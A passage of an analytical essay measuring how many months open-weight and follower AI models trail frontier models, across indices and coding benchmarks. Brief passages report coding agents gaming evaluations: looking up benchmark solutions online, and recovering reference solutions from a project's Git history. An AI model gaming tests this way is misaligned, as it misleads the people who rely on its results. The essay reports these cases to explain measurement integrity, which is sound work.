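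Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, but Opus 4.6 had completed 28 in its best attempt. Counting only full completions makes progress look more sudden than it was, because the score stays at zero while models improve, until one completes every step.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at 80% success. That horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above the trend. *How good is Mythos?*, which pools several organisations' tests, finds a smaller jump, with Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 ahead by 1.4 months. AISI's tasks were too easy to settle the size of the jump. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt, so the results set no firm upper limit on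 its horizon. Both analyses still place the two models close together.

UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5 in the same report. It also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. UK AISI concludes that a notable jump does not always need a new model release. OpenAI had thus matched the early April version of Mythos Preview, but that model kept improving under the same name.

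As with GPT-5.2 after Opus 4.5, an interval of 16 days points to parallel development, not copying.

### From internal use in February to Fable 5 in June

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after the company spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had not tested earlier models this way. Through Project Glasswing, the company then offered access to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for defensive security work only. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes the recipients as a "handpicked group of tech and cybersecurity companies". METR, Epoch AI and government bodies also tested the model, but ordinary programmers could not use it.

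Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was the best Claude model the public could use, but Anthropic's launch chart showed it below Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company's explanation that it had added safeguards that block high-risk security requests and wanted to learn from their use before a broad release of "Mythos-class models". When Willison (2026) linked to AISI's results on 30 April, he pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Anthropic still had no public equivalent a month later. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, rates that model below Mythos Preview overall.

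On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Fable series. It has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, plus filters for requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a filter goes to Opus 4.8. On other work, including most coding, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. The public therefore got a model at least as strong as Mythos Preview 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced and 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using such a model.

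These dates affect the size of the jump as well as the length of the lag. *How good is Mythos?* dates every other model from its general release but has to date Mythos Preview from its announcement, which makes its lead look larger. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in June, the estimated lead of one to two months would have disappeared. Counting from 24 February would add six weeks to the lead. Neither correction is fair on its own, because other developers also use their models before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, published results for its reasoning model o3 months before customers could buy it.

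The lag between the two companies depends just as much on which dates are compared. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview by 16 days counting from Anthropic's announcement, and by 58 days counting from Anthropic's first internal use. The 58-day figure compares Anthropic's internal date with OpenAI's public one, although OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before 23 April. The lag between internal dates could be more or less than 16 days, but calculating it would require OpenAI's internal date.

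## How many months open-weight models trail, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks, but open-weight developers usually need months to match closed models. The gap depends on how it is defined. Three analyses put GLM-5.2, the June 2026 open-weight model, 3.4, 6 and 6.7 months behind, each measured from a different closed model.

### Lag on the day of release

Raschka's calculation uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October to track models over time on one continuous scale. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index gets new tests with each version, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

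| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | First closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | about 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

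Raschka names the closed model only for the last two rows. The closed models in the other three rows are inferred by counting back from the day the weights appeared, which in each case gives the exact release date of a major OpenAI model. The count for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline Willison reported.

The five lags show no steady trend, and the models with the shortest and longest lags came out within a month of each other. Ergo's 175-day lag applies to Amazon, not to open-weight models in general, because anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 to Ergo's 323. Ergo is the best open-weight model from a US developer, so by this measure US open-weight developers are about three months behind Chinese ones.

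The choice of tests can change the measured lag by months. On the Progress Index, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview when it was released, 130 days after OpenAI's model. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and needed an updated version to do it.

### Lag between releases

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It would have grown just as fast if closed developers had released nothing after September.

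Kimi K3 went through a whole cycle. It was 95 days behind when its weights came out and 195 days behind 100 days later, when K3.1 Pro replaced it. Over those 100 days its average lag was 145 days. If a developer's models are L days behind at launch and it releases one every r days, then

average lag = L + r/2

For Kimi K3 that is 95 + 100/2 = 145 days. An average over days exceeds the lag at launch by half the interval between releases. This example follows only one developer. If another had published a stronger open model during those 100 days, the lag of open-weight models as a group would have been shorter.

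The lag at launch better indicates how quickly a developer can reproduce a capability. The daily average is more useful to a company that wants to run its own model, because it gives the typical age of the capability available for download on any given day.

### Epoch AI's three months and four months

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months. Both estimates use the ECI.

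| Period | Average lag | 90% interval | Average score gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 1.1 to 5.3 | 7 points | 0 to 14 |
| 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | not given | 8 points | 7 to 11 |

The unrounded figure for the first period was 3.5 months, so the increase is about half a month. Both 2026 averages are well inside the earlier intervals, so the change cannot be distinguished from noise, but the intervals are also too wide to rule out a real increase.

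Epoch AI also changed its method. For the first estimate, it measured how long after closed models open-weight models reached each level of the index, then averaged those delays. For the second, it took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The first method weights every point on the index equally and the second weights every day equally, so their estimates can differ when progress is uneven.

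"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. That two-month increase is four times the difference between the two published estimates.

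A rough check favours the longer figure. Epoch AI's earlier trend test found that the frontier had been rising by 15.5 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points is just over six months (8 ÷ 15.5 years).

Epoch AI's figures are also hard to compare with Raschka's because the two measure the lag from different dates. Raschka counts from the first day a closed model reached the follower's level, and Epoch AI counts from the last day before the frontier clearly passed that level. In the earlier invented example, the frontier stayed at 60 from 1 March until it jumped to 72 on 1 July. A follower that scores 60 on 2 July is four months behind by Raschka's rule but two days behind by Epoch AI's.

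Each estimate has known biases. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few test results to score some recent open models, including MiniMax-M2, which probably made the gap look too large. In May, it said the true gap may be larger than measured because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. Averages over long periods also hide large swings. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there was no gap for a few weeks.

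Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a different method and found a similar gap. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons, with data up to 1 September, and estimated the gap at 4.4 months. The agreement is only weak support, since METR has tested few open-weight models. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy.

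### GLM-5.2: 3.4 months and nine points behind

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), compares each record-setting open-weight model with the first closed model to reach its score on the Intelligence Index. The comparison dates from 17 June 2026, one day after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released eight days before the comparison, scored 60.

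GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months and nine points behind. If the best closed model in June had scored 52, the lag would still have been 3.4 months, but the score gap would have been one point. The two longer lags for GLM-5.2 come from Cloutier and colleagues, who count from GPT-5.2, and Lambert, who counts from Opus 4.5.

According to yaroslavvb, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to a low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In June, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line through the index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, and the line reached a lag of zero on that date. He doubted the result because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Most of the improvement was in coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown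 moderately. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open model's lag was 93 days.

Later estimates also show longer lags for other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in judging photographs of furniture assembly. A general index mixes these skills with coding, so it probably overstates the lag on public coding tests.

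Changing the mix of tests can also change the gap. On 23 October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Four days later, Artificial Analysis published version 5 of the index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58. The gap had grown from three points to 12, although neither model had changed.

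Version 5 draws 60% of its weight from tests with private problems or answers, and it also includes more science. The widest gaps were on a set of expert questions, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and the leader 68%, and on scientific research tasks, where the scores were 34% and 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67%, so the 12-point gap does not show that it trails in coding.

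Kimi's weights were not yet public on 27 October, and the best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. When Kimi's weights were published eight days later, the gap shrank by more than half. The gap widened again when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. That model scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 19 points above Kimi's October result.

### The open-weight developers and their models

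| Developer | Main releases of 2026 | Size and licence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (27 January), K2.6 (20 April), K3 (July), K3.1 Pro (4 November) | K3: 2.8 trillion parameters; K2.5 and K2.6: unrestricted use |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (11 February), GLM-5.1 (7 April), GLM-5.2 (16 June), GLM-5.3 (by August) | GLM-5: unrestricted use |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro and V4 Flash (24 April), V4.1 Flash (by late October) | V4 Pro and V4 Flash: unrestricted use |
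| Amazon | Ergo (1 December) | 1.1 trillion parameters; Amazon's own licence |

Epoch AI classes weights as "unrestricted use" when they carry no significant limits on what users may do with them. Such a model is not necessarily open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's report counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the required data recipe.

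MiniMax belongs to the same group. Its M2.5 came within a point of Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified in February. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but keeps some closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through a service.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with about one trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has almost three times as many. K3.1 Pro followed K3 by about three months and did not require a new model of that size. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* from Moonshot describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of text. Most of the added work was reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro.

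On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis and Amazon ran the same test on K3.1 Pro and measured 67% and 63.3%, which supports Moonshot's result for the model. Moonshot also reduced the hacking material in the training data before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

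Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight language model, and TrustList's *Ergo* gives its technical details. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups and uses only some of them for each token. Only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters are active at a time, so it is faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. Its files still take up 626 gigabytes in their most compact form, far more than an ordinary computer can load into memory. Ergo reads and writes only text, so a programmer cannot show it a screenshot of a faulty page.

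Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models, and ran most of the tests itself:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 69.9 | 31.2 |

On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in Amazon's comparison, and Ergo was one point behind Fable 5.2. On FrontierSWE v2, Ergo scored highest among open-weight models, but it got less than half of Fable 5.2's score and only matched Opus 4.8 from May. A buyer could conclude that open-weight models have caught up or that they are at least six months behind, depending on which of these public coding tests they consult.

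### How many developers passed Opus 4.5

A lag usually describes only the first open-weight developer to reach a level. The more developers follow, and the sooner they do, the less depends on that one company. Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 on the ECI. Z.ai passed that score with GLM-5.1 (149.94) on 7 April 2026, 134 days after Opus 4.5's release, and Moonshot passed it with Kimi K2.6 (151.60) on 20 April, after 147 days. GLM-5.1's margin of 0.05 points means little because its score has a confidence interval of 147.6 to 157.1.

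Epoch AI had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, but the Intelligence Index has scores for some of the missing models. Opus 4.5 scored 49 on the index in January. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, gives 54 for Kimi K2.6, 54 for MiMo V2.5 Pro (from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi) and 52 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the index used the same tests in January and April, three developers had passed Opus 4.5 on it by the end of April.

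Across the two indices, four open-weight developers reached the level of Opus 4.5 with models released in April: Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. The first took more than four months to reach it, but the next three followed within about three weeks. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.1 closed, a downloadable model at that level would have arrived only 13 days later. Amazon became at least the fifth such developer in December, because Ergo matched the much stronger Fable 5 on the Progress Index.

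Amazon's results allow a similar count for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May. By 1 December, models from Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai had passed it on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mistral Large 4 had passed it only on Terminal-Bench, and Inkling 2 Small, another open-weight model, only on DeepSWE.

### Closed followers and unreleased models

Developers of closed models can trail the frontier too. The table applies Raschka's rule to the scores that Epoch AI published in May.

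| Model | Developer | Weights | Release | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | closed | 9 July 2025 | none earlier | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | closed | 19 February 2026 | none earlier | 0 days |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | closed | 31 March 2026 | GPT-5 | 236 days |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | open | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5 | 243 days |
| Muse Spark | Meta | closed | 8 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 days |
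| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | open | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |

These lags are rough, because small differences in score can change them by months. Grok 4 set a record by 0.16 points, but if it had scored 0.2 points lower, it would have been 84 days behind OpenAI's o3. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.6 points higher, it would have been 140 days behind instead of 243.

Even so, the closed models from US companies were closer to the frontier than the open models were. Google did not trail on this index in early 2026, though by October its Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and only four ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's closed model was about as far behind as Z.ai's open one. This suggests that open-weight models lag more because of which companies make them than because their weights are published, although one closed Chinese model is weak evidence.

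These figures count only released models. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was about as strong as GPT-5.5, and Anthropic announced it 16 days before GPT-5.5's release and had used it internally since 24 February. If Mythos Preview also reached Kimi K3's level, the lag was 111 days from the announcement and 153 days from Anthropic's first internal use. Followers also have unreleased models. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and must have had the model for some time before that.

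Delays between training and release could make open developers look faster than they are, particularly if closed developers now spend longer on safety tests. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that this explains the shorter catch-up times of 2026. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the delay before the release of Fable 5 was 114 days, about half as long.

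## FrontierCode, Real-SWE and other tests on fresh or private code

Many of the short lags were measured on public tests, which followers may have learned to pass without becoming equally good at other work. Several companies have therefore built coding tests from new tasks or private code. Some of these tests show a much wider gap than the public ones, and others show almost none.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

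SWE-bench Verified's tests reject some correct solutions and accept some incorrect ones. OpenAI's audit found faults in 16% of the benchmark's problems and left most of the others unchecked. By comparison, MiniMax M2.5 scored only 0.7 points below Opus 4.5, a difference of three or four problems.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the tests also pass many patches that maintainers would not merge. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason, such as a failure of the main function, damage to other code or poor quality.

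Contamination adds to these faults, and Anthropic found signs of it in Mythos Preview. If a leader and a follower have both memorised the same answers, the gap between their scores narrows even though the gap in their abilities does not.

An agent with internet access can also look up an answer during the test. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents most often exploited the benchmark by finding solutions online, and runs that do this now score zero.

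### FrontierCode: whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, introduced FrontierCode in June 2026 to test whether a patch is good enough to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the model has to infer the rest from the codebase and its style guidelines.

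The maintainers write a list of criteria for each task and mark some as blocking, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Hidden tests check the patch's behaviour. Other checks limit which files it may change and confirm that the agent's new tests fail on the unrepaired code. A language model judges readability and style. Another adapts the hidden tests when a valid solution uses different function names, so fewer correct patches fail. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. In version 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a patch that passes every blocking criterion scores between 70% and 100%.

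One FrontierCode task requires a helper function that prints warnings, to be used everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its text, the first line of these warnings will be separated from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scored zero. Other maintainers might have accepted it, so FrontierCode scores depend on the standards of the people who wrote the tasks.

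Cognition keeps the tasks private, so developers cannot train on them. But it lets any developer have its models evaluated, so a developer could still adjust a model until its score rises.

### A 28-point gap on version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, compares eight models on the new version and its predecessor, each at its best effort setting.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
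|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | closed | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | closed | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | closed | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | closed | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
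| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | open | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

All eight models score within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. The main division on version 2.0 separates Anthropic and OpenAI from the other developers. The closed models from Google, xAI, Meta and Cognition score closer to the open-weight models than to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

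Open-weight models look better in a second set of results, from Artificial Analysis, which ran the same 132 tasks three times each. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports scores of 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 25.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gemini's score agrees with Cognition's result, but DeepSeek's is almost nine points higher, which puts an open-weight model ahead of Google's. Artificial Analysis tested DeepSeek version 1017, which may be newer than the one Cognition used. The set-ups may also have differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition ran models in various harnesses on the earlier version of the benchmark, including Claude Code, Codex and its own Devin.

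The table shows score gaps, not lags in months. To calculate a lag, Cognition would have to run closed models from early 2026 on version 2.0 and find the first one that reached 17.7%. Score gaps can also close quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 13 days later, it reported 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which is 15 points above Cognition's figure for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Tuning, harder tasks or larger changes

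The gap may have widened because the followers had tuned their models to the older test. When FrontierCode was new, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, trailed Opus 4.8 by 18 points on the 100 hardest tasks. On version 1.1, whose main set also has 100 tasks, Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5.5 by only 10 points. The gap then widened again on a new set of tasks, as it would if part of the progress had been specific to the old set.

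But a change in difficulty can have the same effect without any tuning. The June results show this, because no developer could have tuned a model to a test that had just appeared. Lu and colleagues published scores for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Subtracting one group from the next gives approximate scores for three separate groups of 50:

| FrontierCode tasks, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points |
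|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% | 8 |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% | 27 |
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% | 10 |

The same two models were 8, 27 or 10 points apart, depending on how hard the tasks were. Both could do most of the easy tasks and neither could do many of the hardest, so the gap was clear only in the middle group. A test with many very easy and very hard tasks makes the gaps between models look smaller, even if its average score is about 50%. Version 1.1 may have been such a test.

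The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to check this explanation against the October table. If the two versions differ only in difficulty and discrimination, the scores on version 1.1 should predict those on version 2.0. The scores of Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 are enough to set the formula's constants, and they imply that version 2.0 separates models about 3.2 times as sharply. The formula then predicts the other six scores:

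| Model | Predicted on version 2.0 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 31.4% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 25.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.1% | 19.3% |

Five of the six predictions are within 3.5 points, so a sharper test explains most of the results in the table. The check cannot rule out tuning that raised all the followers' scores on version 1.1 by a similar amount, but it makes it unlikely that one or two open-weight developers tuned their models much more than Google, xAI and Meta did.

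SWE-2 is the exception, scoring 7.5 points below its prediction. Cognition built both the test and the model, so it had the best opportunity to tune one to the other, perhaps unintentionally. That could explain the shortfall, but so could chance or a change of harness. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells coding agents and argues that the usual benchmarks miss what its customers need. However, it published version 2.0, on which SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth, and this is some evidence that it did not design that version to favor its own model.

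The remaining explanation is that the leaders are better at large changes. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. Cognition also put more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part nearby has the same bug. A thorough agent fixes both.

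Version 2.0 also has 43% more blocking criteria, but the number of criteria alone would not have widened the gap much. Suppose one model meets each requirement 94% of the time and another 92% of the time. If a task has ten independent requirements, the first model passes 54% of tasks and the second 43%. With 14 requirements, they pass 42% and 31%, so the gap stays at 11 points. For the gap to reach 28 points, the weaker models must fail the added requirements disproportionately often.

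That points to a real difference in ability, but not necessarily in handling large changes. Cognition changed task size, grading strictness and the mix of work at the same time, and added security patches and performance improvements. Scores broken down by the size of the reference solution would show how much size matters. The evidence so far favours a real gap that version 1.1 made look smaller, though tuning may also have contributed to a lesser extent.

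Secrecy cannot explain the difference between the versions, because Cognition kept the tasks of both private. The kind of task mattered more.

### Real-SWE: 640 runs of ten tasks

FrontierCode uses open-source projects, so models may have seen the code in training even when the tasks are new. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), published in September, uses private code that the company licensed from businesses, including an events app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. In one task, the agent must repair an invoicing system that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service, and some customers are exempt. The repaired system must also report each sale to the tax service once the customer has paid.

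Specific Labs ran eight models on ten tasks, eight times each, for 640 runs in total. Most models ran in their developer's own harness, but GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code.

| Model | Weights | Runs solved, out of 80 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | 19 | 23.8% |
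| Muse Spark 1.3 | closed | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 13 | 16.2% |

The 640 runs provide less information than 640 independent results would, because each model attempted every task eight times. Fable 5.1 succeeded in eight more runs than GLM-5.3, so a single task that Fable always solved and GLM never did could account for the whole ten-point difference.

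If all 80 of Fable's runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way. If the runs on each task all succeeded or all failed, there would be only ten independent results, and the margin would be about 30 points. The real margin is somewhere in between. The web-framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) similarly told readers to treat the scores on its own coding benchmark as "21 observations" instead of 63 independent trials, because each model had attempted the same tasks three times.

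Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because all the models attempted the same tasks. But ten tasks are too few to establish the order of adjacent models in the table, or to measure a lag in months. Every system failed most of its attempts at these tasks. The results show no clear separation between closed and open models, since GLM-5.3 ranked above three closed models and Kimi K3 above one.

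### Four to six months on public tests, eight to ten on private ones

The broadest comparison of public and private tests is *How far behind are open models?*, a spring 2026 analysis co-written by Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark. It uses nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so.

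In about 110 such measurements, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. This agreement is useful because the public and private groups share no benchmarks.

These lags are not comparable with lags measured on the day an open model is released. An open model that raises the open-weight record from 40% to 60% crosses four thresholds at once (45%, 50%, 55% and 60%). Closed models may have passed the lowest of these ten months earlier and the highest only four months earlier. The lag at release would be four months, but the threshold method counts a separate delay for each closed model that was first to pass one of the thresholds. This is why Kimi K2.5 has a ten-month measurement in the data, although it was less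 than ten months behind when it came out. The same method is used for public and private tests, so it does not explain the difference between them.

Private tests have other weaknesses. Testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep the problems secret, and a faulty installation can lower the models' scores. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, send its problems to closed developers' own services. Leaks through either route would raise closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag.

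Many private benchmarks have also tested few open models. For example, ARC-AGI-2 had no official score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had measured the model at 46% on its own version of the test, but the analysis left this out because the conditions differed. In the comments, one of the authors agreed that an official score in that range would add measurements of about five months and eight to nine months, and could change the results. Where a test lacked a major model, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the data point was still valid, and the authors overruled it in some cases.

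The public and private benchmarks also test different skills. Only four of the 17 mainly concern software or machine-learning work: Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench, which are public, and WeirdML and METR's time horizons, which are private. The private group has more puzzles and very hard mathematics. If open models are weaker at those, they would trail further on the private tests even if no answers to the public ones had leaked. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers could write one set of coding tasks, publish a random half, and compare how far open models trail on each half a year later.

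The analysis speculates that the gap on real work is larger still, because closed developers have more business customers and more varied data.

### Databricks: a tie on typical company work

A July 2026 test by the data company Databricks contradicts this speculation, at least for one kind of work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues) reports that GLM-5.2 was in the highest of three performance tiers and statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights 19 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.8, so the lag behind Opus 4.8 on this private code was under three weeks. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 by then, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 had reached the frontier.

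The team took recent changes that Databricks engineers had written by hand, described the goal of each without giving away the solution, and withheld the tests. Staff checked every task and rewrote tests that would have rejected valid alternatives. Some early scores looked too good. Although the benchmark was private, the records of the runs showed that an agent could recover the engineers' solution from the project's Git history, the log of all past and later changes. The team then cut the agents off from the history.

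Several features of the test make a tie more likely. The tasks were self-contained and required changes to only a few parts of the codebase, and the team made sure the prompts specified them well. Hidden tests decided whether a solution passed, and no maintainer judged its quality. Opus 4.8 solved 87% of the tasks, the same rate as on the easiest third of FrontierCode in June, where Kimi K2.6 was only eight points behind. A Hacker News commenter read the published chart as showing a pass rate of about 87.5% for GLM-5.2 and 90% for the best setting of Opus 4.8.

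Gaba and colleagues do not give the number of tasks, and a statistical tie is weaker evidence of equal ability when there are fewer tasks. With 100 tasks, for example, a test at this success rate could miss a true difference of up to about nine points. Databricks also sells software for routing work between models and has been working on serving GLM, so it gains if customers stop relying on one expensive supplier. But the company is also acting on the result. It plans to make GLM-5.2 the everyday model for its own developers, according to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*.

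The Databricks and FrontierCode results are compatible if the gap between open-weight and closed models grows as the work gets harder and the instructions leave more out. Databricks found that about a quarter of its engineers' requests to coding agents were of low complexity and 60% were of medium complexity. For most of these requests, an open-weight model released within weeks of a closed one may work equally well. The remaining 15% are closer to what FrontierCode 2.0 measures, and a company that switches to an open-weight model could see a much larger drop in quality on them.

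## How followers catch up: distillation, published methods and computing power

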